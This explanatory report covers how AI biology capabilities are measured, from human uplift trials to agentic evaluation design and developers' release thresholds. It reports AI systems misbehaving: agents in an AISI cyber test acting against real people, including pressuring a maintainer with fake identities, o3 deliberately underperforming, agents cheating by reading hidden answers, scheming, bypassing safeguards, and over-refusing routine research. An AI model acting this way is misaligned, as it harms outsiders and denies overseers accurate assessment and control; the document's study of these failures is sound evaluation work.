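Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while the experts scored 22.2 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison could favour the novices if they spent longer.

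The models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2 per cent and novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent, about half as much. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. But a few participants had found some of that exam's questions online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early, so the result is poor evidence that people improve on what the AI does alone.

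AI did not help on a long virology design task, where the average score was 58.2 per cent without it and 53.4 per cent with it. Participants already had the key scientific paper from the researchers, so they didn't need AI to find it. Much of AI's value on such tasks may therefore lie in finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

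Nearly 90 per cent of participants with AI did not mention any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is less direct than a count of refusals, because some people may have met a refusal and not mentioned it. Still, it suggests that safeguards seldom hindered people who worked on dual-use questions for hours and could choose between several models.

### Why the results differ

The obvious explanation is that a model can do much of a computer task itself but cannot do physical laboratory work. The laboratory trial offers some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows people what to do with their hands better than text does.

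Hands-on skill is only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial's transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had often given wrong advice. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used them. In their last attempts, only 29 of the 60 followed a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) finished the task. Bench work had looked like the main obstacle because the original analysis compared those 12 with the 56 it counted as choosing correctly.

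If all 60 had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at lab work. The count covers only the AI group, so it cannot show whether people would have chosen better with the web alone.

Models of the same generation helped much more in the computer study than in the laboratory, perhaps partly because of how the questions were worded. Zhang and colleagues gave participants complete questions, mostly written by experts, that they could pass on to several models. Beginners in the laboratory had to describe their problems in their own words, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed much worse when prompts were poor.

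A static score can overstate how much a model will help a beginner in the lab. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, yet people with access to it completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than people without it.

The same kind of score can understate help with computer work. The biggest gain in the computer study was on ABC-Bench's fragment-design task, where novices averaged 0.17 without AI and 0.78 with it. The expert biologists in ABC-Bench's own study averaged 0.33. A question-based test doesn't measure help in which the AI can write and correct the code. The size of the gain is uncertain because the 47 people were spread across several coding and design tasks, which probably left few people in each group.

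### Newer models and automated laboratories

Neither study gave people an agent that could run laboratory equipment. In *LabApprentice* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran programs for a robot and other instruments, though the researchers still operated the bench. A robot could make up for a novice's lack of hands-on skill, or the novice might be unable to set it up. The existing trials cannot show which is more likely.

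Researchers planning a new trial would have to decide what equipment to give the control group. If both groups have the same robots, the trial measures what the agent adds. Giving the control group an ordinary lab bench would instead measure the combined effect of the agent and the robots. That comparison is closer to the risk from someone who gains access to an automated laboratory, but a positive result would not show whether the agent was responsible.

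Better advice alone could change the outcome, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. In November 2026, the group still described trials with more advanced models as future work, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial since.

After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change in later trials. They predicted that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. If they are right about 2026, another trial of the same size would almost certainly find no significant difference. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how a large effect would change the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent of participants succeeded with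 AI and 5 per cent without it.

Trials with novices also cannot test the concern that well-equipped groups have the most to gain from agents. According to METR, trials with expert teams would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But the trial occupied four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use between trials.

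METR adds that most of the costs are fixed, so it is easy to give participants another model. That helps test whether current AI as a whole makes a difference. Comparing one model with another, or detecting a smaller gain, would take many more people, each of whom needs bench space for weeks. A cheaper way to increase statistical power is to measure something that more people can achieve. More than half of the control group grew cells, and that task gave the trial its clearest result. But success at one easier task is weaker evidence that a novice could complete the whole sequence.

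## How to test the whole agent

Trials with people take too long to repeat for every new model and harness, so most evaluations test the agent without a human user. The agent's score depends on many choices the evaluators make, so two competent teams could report very different results for the same agent. In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) use RAND's own evaluations to show how choices in defining, designing, running, scoring and documenting a test change what its result implies about risk. They consider agentic tests promising, but warn that evaluators often leave these choices unstated or poorly documented.

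### Defining the system and the threat

A score can apply to a bare model, a model in a particular harness, or the service that customers use, which may add a content filter. The chemistry comparison found that the same harness can weaken one model's refusals and leave another's unchanged, so evaluators should test each model both alone and inside the harness, and repeat the test whenever either changes. For the laundry-enzyme company, such changes would include a new model version, a new tool or an edit to the agent's standing instructions. The Frontier Model Forum also wants evaluators to test agents together with the biological tools they use.

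Testers should define the threat just as precisely. A test of misuse by beginners should give the agent the vague, partly mistaken instructions a beginner would write, while a test of misuse by a skilled group should use an expert's instructions and better tools. A test for unwanted actions has to measure what the agent will do, not just what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem". No number of well-behaved runs can prove that an agent will always behave well, whereas one success is enough to prove that it has an ability.

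Chan and colleagues sort biological AI systems into risk tiers according to what the systems can do, how easily people can access them and how serious the consequences could be. They offer the tiers as a rough guide for governance, not a validated scale. An agentic test usually measures only what a system can do.

A test's scope also limits what evaluators can conclude from it. RAND studied only the early stages of using biological tools, which it regards as a possible entry point to many kinds of risk. It did not test whether agents can use such tools to design something new, but recommended doing so.

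### Choosing tasks

An agent may answer correctly from memory of the published result, without using the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) argues that a good task should test "evidence grounding", meaning that the agent derived its conclusion from the data supplied in that run. The paper's method is to run the same agent on altered versions of a task and check whether its answer changes to match the evidence. In the enzyme project, evaluators could swap the best and worst variants' measurements. An agent that still recommends the original best variant is probably not using the measurements, unless it explains why it distrusts them.

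A safety test that contains only harmful requests gives a perfect score to an agent that refuses everything. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* presents BioSecBench-Refusal, which avoids this problem by combining 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard with 61 routine analyses adapted from published research. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, refusal rates ranged from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous tasks and from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine analyses. Nearly every combination refused the routine analyses more often than the hazardous tasks.

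That pattern would make refusals a worse filter than chance. Suppose an agent refuses 40 per cent of routine requests and 30 per cent of those that conceal a hazard, and that 10 of every 1,000 requests conceal one. For every 1,000 requests, it would refuse 396 routine ones and three hazardous ones. About 0.8 per cent of the requests it refused would be hazardous, compared with 1.2 per cent of those it accepted.

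However, the experts who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided obvious warning words, while the routine tasks are full of terms such as "pathogen". The results therefore do not show that agents refuse honest researchers more often than openly malicious users. Combinations that refused more of the hazardous tasks also refused more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio concludes that the surface wording of a request triggers both kinds of refusal. That may be right, but the correlation would also be high if some developers were stricter than others.

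Most refusals came from the developer's filter, which blocked the request before the model could process it. With GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40 per cent of routine tasks and the model refused only 4 per cent. A developer can change the filter without changing the model, so evaluators should report the two separately. LatchBio also asked agents to judge whether a task should go ahead, rather than carry it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of the concealed hazards, up from 13 per cent. With 46 tasks, that is a gain of three tasks at most, and LatchBio calls the estimates preliminary.

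Tests of an agent connected to a laboratory should also cover the laboratory's own defences. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes that an independent AI overseer check any sequence an agent sends to a cloud laboratory before the laboratory makes it. Evaluators could test such a check with a harmless stand-in, such as an ordinary dye that they declare off limits. The agent would submit a mixture of permitted and prohibited experiments, and the evaluators would examine the instruments' records to confirm that no prohibited experiment had started. They would also count how many permitted experiments the check blocked. Some prohibited steps should appear only in a later revision of a plan, because agents such as AutoDNA's rewrite scripts after work has begun.

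The check should be somewhere the agent cannot skip it. The Frontier Model Forum points to experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into individual biological tools. A good test would therefore confirm that the laboratory's control software runs nothing without approval, whatever the agent does. The dye cannot show whether the check would recognise a dangerous sequence, so people with permission to handle such sequences would need to test that separately.

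### Setting the tools and the budget

The tools an agent is given can determine whether a test finds a problem. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of scheming, in which a model uses deception to pursue a conflicting goal. Removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59 to 3 per cent, so evaluators who left that tool out would have reported almost none. Of the 40 agent safety benchmarks in the review, 26 gave agents only a restricted set of tools, so some of the good behaviour they recorded may have occurred only because agents lacked the tools to misbehave.

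Evaluators also limit how much computing an agent can use on each task. AISI found that raising these limits changed the agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the leading models appeared to be improving. An agent that fails after an hour might have succeeded in five, and someone determined could pay for the extra four hours. A test of dangerous abilities should therefore use several limits and report whether the score is still rising at the highest one.

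Internet access is harder to decide on. An agent may fail without it because it lacks an instruction manual, but an agent that has it can look up the test's answers and affect people outside the test.

### Running the test without harming outsiders

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how a test with live access went wrong in July 2026. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting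 harm.

Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. That is 21 per cent of the model's 43 runs, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would overstep elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended limits, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

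AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had gone undetected since 25 July because no system was checking the agents' actions as they happened. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it thought models with safety training would not need the instruction. It is now adding live monitoring and finer controls on network access, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Evaluators of laboratory agents face a similar problem, since an agent with a working email account could order materials from a real supplier.

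AISI also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for earlier cases it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A person who spent five seconds on each message would need more than 5,500 hours, or about three working years, so reviews this large require software.

AISI could not determine when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its evidence is mixed. In separate incidents at Anthropic, evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid.

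An agent that correctly recognises a test can also mislead evaluators, by behaving better than it would in ordinary use or by deliberately doing badly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) quotes a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, and so "should intentionally answer incorrectly".

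Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Evaluators can count the runs in which an agent mentions that it might be in a test, but this gives only a minimum, because an agent can recognise a test without saying so. They can learn more by varying the cues. For example, they could tell the agent in half the runs that an instrument is simulated and say nothing in the others. If the agent takes more risks in one half, its beliefs about the test are affecting the result. If it behaves the same in both, the evaluators learn less, since it may have guessed in every run that the instrument was simulated.

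### Scoring the route as well as the result

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators have to read an agent's logs to know what its score means. Their definition of a log includes the agent's starting instructions, its whole trajectory and the final grading. Evaluators have used logs to catch agents that "reproduced" a figure by reading existing text files instead of running the analysis. They have also used logs to find errors that made agents look worse than they were, including a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 per cent. Shortcuts appear to be common in some fields. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

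Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate the method with results from 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and has to follow company policy. The score is the estimated chance that an agent gets a task right five times in a row, averaged over the tasks. This is a demanding standard, because an agent that gets a task right 80 per cent of the time will get it right five times in a row only 33 per cent of the time.

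The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better models failed more often than weaker ones. They then used two language models to assess from the logs whether the agent's answer should have counted as correct, and checked each questionable task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

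These figures imply that agents scored an average of 1.6 per cent on the faulty tasks, so every agent effectively got a zero on half of the benchmark. But the true correction could be somewhat smaller, because the researchers searched for tasks that agents failed. That search would find errors that lower scores but miss errors that let agents pass when they should have failed.

The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, a simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were about the same. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but a difference of that size would matter to an airline choosing between the two.

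More careful design could have prevented faults in half of the airline tasks, but designers cannot foresee every shortcut and need logs to discover the ones they missed. An agent that finds an unexpected way to succeed deserves credit if the same method would work in practice. Reading the answer from a file left in the test environment does not meet that condition.

The cost of reading logs is a more serious problem. A long trajectory can run to a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and evaluators may need to put it through an expensive model several times while they refine their criteria. That money could instead pay for more tasks or runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that evaluators learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs, and that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task. Both claims are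 plausible, but the airline study does not compare spending on log reading with spending on more tasks or runs.

How accurate an automated judge must be depends on what evaluators want to know. If they want to find rare, dangerous actions, Kirgis and colleagues advise them to minimise missed cases and accept more false alarms, which people can check by hand. If they want to know whether a behaviour makes success more likely, missed cases and false alarms will both distort the answer. In either case, people should check the judge's labels on logs that were not used to write the criteria. Evaluators should also compare successful and failed runs. If nearly all the shortcuts occurred in runs that failed anyway, they did not inflate the score.

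Automated grading of scientific work needs particular care. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, built an automated grader for written laboratory instructions but concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. They had trouble writing criteria that correctly handled the order of the steps. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark that compares eight models on scientific work, uses a language model only to cross-check a fixed grading procedure on two of its three levels, and its researchers settle any disagreements between the two.

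The way evaluators combine scores can also hide a weakness. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three parts of a task has an ordinary average of 0.63. *DISCERN* uses the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, or 0.43 for this agent. Even that may hide too much when the test is about safety. If the 0.1 is for responding to alarms, evaluators should report it separately so that the other scores can't offset it.

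Graders also need correct answers to compare the agent's work with, and these will become harder to supply. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* points out that experts cannot write the answer key for work that AI does better than they do. Simulations partly avoid this problem, because evaluators choose the true values themselves.

### Documenting and comparing the results

A score is hard to interpret unless the evaluators publish the model version, harness, tools, budget, filters, number of runs and treatment of refusals. Even then, other researchers may not be able to repeat the test, because developers withdraw old models and adjust their filters, websites change, and the same agent can take different steps each time.

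Full documentation can be dangerous. Liu and colleagues withheld the prompt for their most sensitive task, but a log of an agent completing such a task would be more hazardous than the prompt, because it would contain the solution. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive material from logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. That would let a few outsiders check the work, though everyone else would have to trust those evaluators.

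Poor documentation matters more because safety benchmarks for agents rank the same models differently. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks covering harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.10, and unrelated rankings would show at least that much agreement 94 per cent of the time.

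Four random rankings would give an average W of 0.25, so 0.10 is slightly less agreement than chance would usually produce. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of rankings. The small sample does little to explain the lack of agreement, because an average correlation of about 0.26 would have been statistically significant.

The benchmarks can disagree without being wrong. A model could be good at refusing harmful requests but bad at noticing instructions hidden in a web page, so benchmarks that test these abilities separately should rank it differently. Rankings can also look random when models' scores are so close that their order is due to chance. But coming first on one benchmark is not enough to call an agent "safe".

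The review also shows that few benchmarks follow the proposals described above. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 used simplified, sandboxed environments. Twenty-four measured only safety, and just one explicitly measured excessive refusal. None tested what happens when a long conversation fills the model's memory and the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent may stop following it. Li and colleagues propose minimum reporting standards, which would at least make it easier to see why two benchmarks disagree.

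### A specification for the enzyme agent

The laundry-enzyme company could test an agent safely with a simulated instrument. The agent has to find which of eight enzyme variants removes the most of a standard stain at 15°C. A program simulates a heater and a light sensor and adds realistic noise to the readings. It assigns new performance values to the variants in every run, so the agent cannot succeed by remembering an answer. The numbers here are invented.

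| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| System | One named version of the model and harness. The model also takes a version without tools, in which it receives a set of readings as text. |
| Permitted tools | The simulated heater and sensor, Python, the instrument manual, a command to ask a supervisor and a command to stop. No internet access. |
| Stopping rule | The run ends when the agent submits an answer, or after 200 readings or four hours. If an overheating alarm sounds, the agent must switch off the heater and report it. |
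| Success measure | The chosen variant removes at least 95 per cent as much stain as a scientist's choice, and the report agrees with the log. |
| Safety measure | How often the agent stops after a real alarm, and how often it stops needlessly after a harmless notice. |
| Human baseline | Twelve scientists with enzyme experience use the same simulator, manual and limits, after a practice session. |

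The success measure follows *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), which asks whether a scientist would trust the agent's solution in place of their own. An agent passes if

agent's score ≥ (1 − ε) × scientist's score

Here ε is a tolerance that the evaluators and scientists in the field agree on. If ε is 0.05 and the scientist's variant removes 80 per cent of the stain, the agent's must remove at least 76 per cent. The tolerance matters because choosing the slightly worse of two almost equally good variants would not be much of a mistake.

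The evaluators run the agent 60 times, with a real alarm in 30 runs and a harmless notice, such as a reminder to clean a filter, in the other 30. Suppose it chooses an acceptable variant in 51 runs (85 per cent), but the logs show that in nine of these it had opened a settings file containing the hidden values. If those nine count as failures, the success rate falls to 70 per cent. The evaluators should also block access to the file and run the test again, because the agent might have succeeded without using the values in some of those nine runs.

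The agent stops after all 30 alarms, but also after 12 of the 30 harmless notices. If the company looked only at the alarms, it would think the agent was perfectly safe, but staff might switch the feature off because of the needless stops. Stopping after 30 alarms out of 30 is also consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with an agent that ignores nearly one alarm in ten. Showing at the same confidence level that it ignores fewer than one in 100 would take 299 alarms without a miss.

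The human baseline is even less precise. If nine of the 12 scientists succeed, their success rate is 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 95 per cent. The evaluators could not tell from this whether the agent was better or worse than the scientists. They could still compare the kinds of mistakes each made, which may be more useful to a company deciding how to supervise the agent.

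As with DISSECT's matched pairs, the version without tools would help show whether a failure came from reasoning or data collection. An agent may work out that the heater is simulated and take the alarms less seriously, so testers would still need to confirm good results on real equipment with a person standing by.

Repeating even this small test with four models in three harnesses would take 720 runs and up to 2,880 hours of agent time. Reading the logs would take a scientist another 240 hours, at 20 minutes per log. AISI has released a tool that should save some of this time by continuing tests where results are uncertain and stopping them where results are already precise. The company could also use software to sort the logs, so that the scientist reads every run with an ignored alarm but only a random sample of the rest. After a small change to the harness, the company might repeat only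 the alarm runs at first, since a missed alarm would be reason enough to delay using the new version.

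## How developers use these tests in release decisions

No single test can show whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon. To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, the developers of leading models list in advance the abilities that would worry them, test for those abilities, ask experts to interpret the results, and choose safeguards based on their findings.

### From a threshold to a release

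Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines both. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

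Neither definition includes a number. For each automated test, Anthropic chooses a score it would consider notable, then weighs all the results together with experts' reports. Its safeguards for models at CB-1 include filters that check requests as they arrive, rewards for people who find ways past the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

A release decision also covers who can use a model. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

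### Ruling a capability out or in

Failing a test rules out a capability (shows that the model lacks it) if nearly every model with the capability would pass. Passing rules the capability in (shows that the model has it) if hardly any model without it would pass.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. On their test, 95 per cent of models with the ability pass, as do 20 per cent of models without it. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 6 per cent. If it passes, the chance rises to 83 per cent. Now suppose the test is saturated, so that 99 per cent of models pass whether or not they have the ability. The chance then stays at 50 per cent after either result.

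When developers cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, they have to decide whether to assume it does. Anthropic faced this decision with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and chose to add safeguards. Its *System card* (2025) for that model covered LAB-Bench and a set of questions about bioweapons, among other tests. For Mythos 5.1, the only question set left in the biological risk section was the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic still finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1, so it treats its most capable models as if they have.

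Anthropic has also moved away from treating thresholds as yes-or-no questions. The version of the policy adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

### Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1

The tests of Mythos 5.1 matter for later decisions because Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with it. The table leaves out some smaller exercises.

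| Test | Type | Notable result, if set in advance | Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Questions, some with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Two long virology tasks | Agentic | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| DNA-fragment design | Automated design task | All criteria met for 10 of 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
| RNA modelling and design | Agentic, compared with 57 people | Above the 75th percentile of people | Above it |
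| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Agentic | Better than a basic use of a protein model | Better |
| Expert red-teaming | People using the model | None | Median of 2 out of 4 from biologists |
| Planning exercise on crop disease | Teams using the model | None | Generalists nearly matched specialists |

For the RNA task, the model had a graphics processor, Python libraries, two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The people in the comparison, whom Anthropic describes as leading candidates in the US job market for machine learning in biology, had two to three hours. For the virus-shell task, which used a harmless type of virus common in gene therapy, the limits were 24 hours and two million tokens. Both tasks used unpublished data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But the model worked in a general Python environment, so the results may understate what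 it could do in a specialised research harness such as Biomni.

Recent Claude models all score far above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. It is also too imprecise to rank the models. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on an older version of the test software, but the order reversed after Anthropic updated the software, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. The DNA-fragment test comes from SecureBio, which also built ABC-Bench. The test's grader may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not, and Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

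The RNA and virus-shell tasks were meant to give early warning of CB-2. Anthropic calls success on them "necessary but insufficient" evidence of the abilities they cover. A poor score would therefore have been reassuring. But Mythos 5.1 did well on both, so the case for ruling out CB-2 had to come from people.

Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third chemist gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

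The planning exercise came closest to suggesting that the model had reached CB-2. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Teams with specialists did slightly better overall than teams with generalists, but graders could not reliably tell their plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists were better at noticing technical problems that the model had missed, but they were not necessarily world-leading. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

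Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 because it rarely produced new ideas, accepted users' weak assumptions, sometimes misrepresented published findings and gave overconfident estimates. These are reasonable grounds, since a team that needs an expert to catch the model's mistakes has not replaced the expert. But most of the people in these exercises used an earlier version without the usual safety training, and Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses were worse in that version. Some of the evidence against CB-2 may therefore come from how Anthropic prepared the model for testing. The company said this modestly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

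### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. The Opus 5.5 *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that had counted against CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that outside evaluators, including METR and the research group Frontier Design, tested the model before release.

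Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which are more restrictive than those on the earlier Opus 5. It therefore tightened access without waiting for a model to reach CB-2, so its judgement about whether a model has reached that threshold matters less.

Stricter safeguards also affect ordinary researchers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) compares how six models responded when asked to research how a laboratory method removes human DNA from patients' samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best answers from two of the open-weight models at 85 per cent and Opus 5's answer at 75 per cent. The comparison used only one question and one grader, but it shows how a stricter filter can lead a researcher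 to use a model whose developer cannot control how it is used.

Developers can adjust some safeguards after release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes system card passages that describe a larger exercise, with one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.

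The participants' opinion is weak evidence because there was no control group. In the trial with novices, a control group was essential for interpreting the cell-growing results. The graders' estimates are also guesses about work that nobody did. If the tasks were comparable, though, a rise from 8.4 to 15 days is large.

The evidence against CB-2 was that no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of experts. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited work that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Some teams also had trouble with the software around the model. Better software could fix this without any change to the model, so part of the low score may reflect the software rather than the model.

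### Would the tests catch a sudden advance?

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubts that the method would warn of a step change. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now hold the models back. He also wants Anthropic to explain what result would have crossed the threshold.

His doubt seems justified. Anthropic described both the gains from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 and the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as modest, and Mowshowitz describes Mythos 5.2 as another modest improvement. Several small steps can add up to a large one, even if no single comparison looks alarming. Fixed scales help because a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 means the same for every model if the graders and tasks stay comparable. But Anthropic has not published a score that would count as reaching CB-2, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated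 version of the threshold.

A breakthrough in how people use a model would be even harder to catch because it could come after release. Anthropic found that better harnesses and prompts reduced some of Mythos 5.1's failures, although gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. Developers could get some protection by repeating the human exercises on released models with the best harnesses then available. They could also publish in advance which results would change the decision, so that outsiders could check whether they had followed their own rule.

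### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two similar levels. "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and "Critical" means that it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken the same approach with Opus 4.

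OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card includes Bio-Probe, the test based on unpublished experiments. Bio-Probe consists of questions, so it cannot show whether the model could carry out the work.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its "critical capability levels" to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for helping with weapons. Such alerts partly address Mowshowitz's concern, provided that progress is gradual enough for a model to trigger one before reaching the dangerous level.

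The companies have also differed in how much they disclose. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he complained that Google had described many tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results, though he found several cases of this in Anthropic's card too. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

Meta's 2026 report on Code World Model, a model for writing and reasoning about code, describes a narrower set of biology tests, which cover knowledge and experimental design but not biological work the model does with tools. Meta concluded that the model added no frontier risks beyond those of existing AI systems, and it released the weights for download.

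The comparison with existing models is a fair way to judge what a release adds. But DISSECT showed that a knowledge test can be a poor guide to biological work that requires code. This matters more for a model designed for coding, which may be useful in biology mainly because it can operate other software. Meta also cannot recall the weights if someone later builds a harness that makes the model more dangerous than it appeared in testing.

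### When someone else builds the agent

If the laundry-enzyme company connects a released model to its own tools and laboratory, the model's developer may never have tested that combination. OpenAI could not have learned from testing GPT-5.2 alone how often it would give harmful answers inside DrugAgent, and DrugAgent's developers had no control over how OpenAI trained the model.

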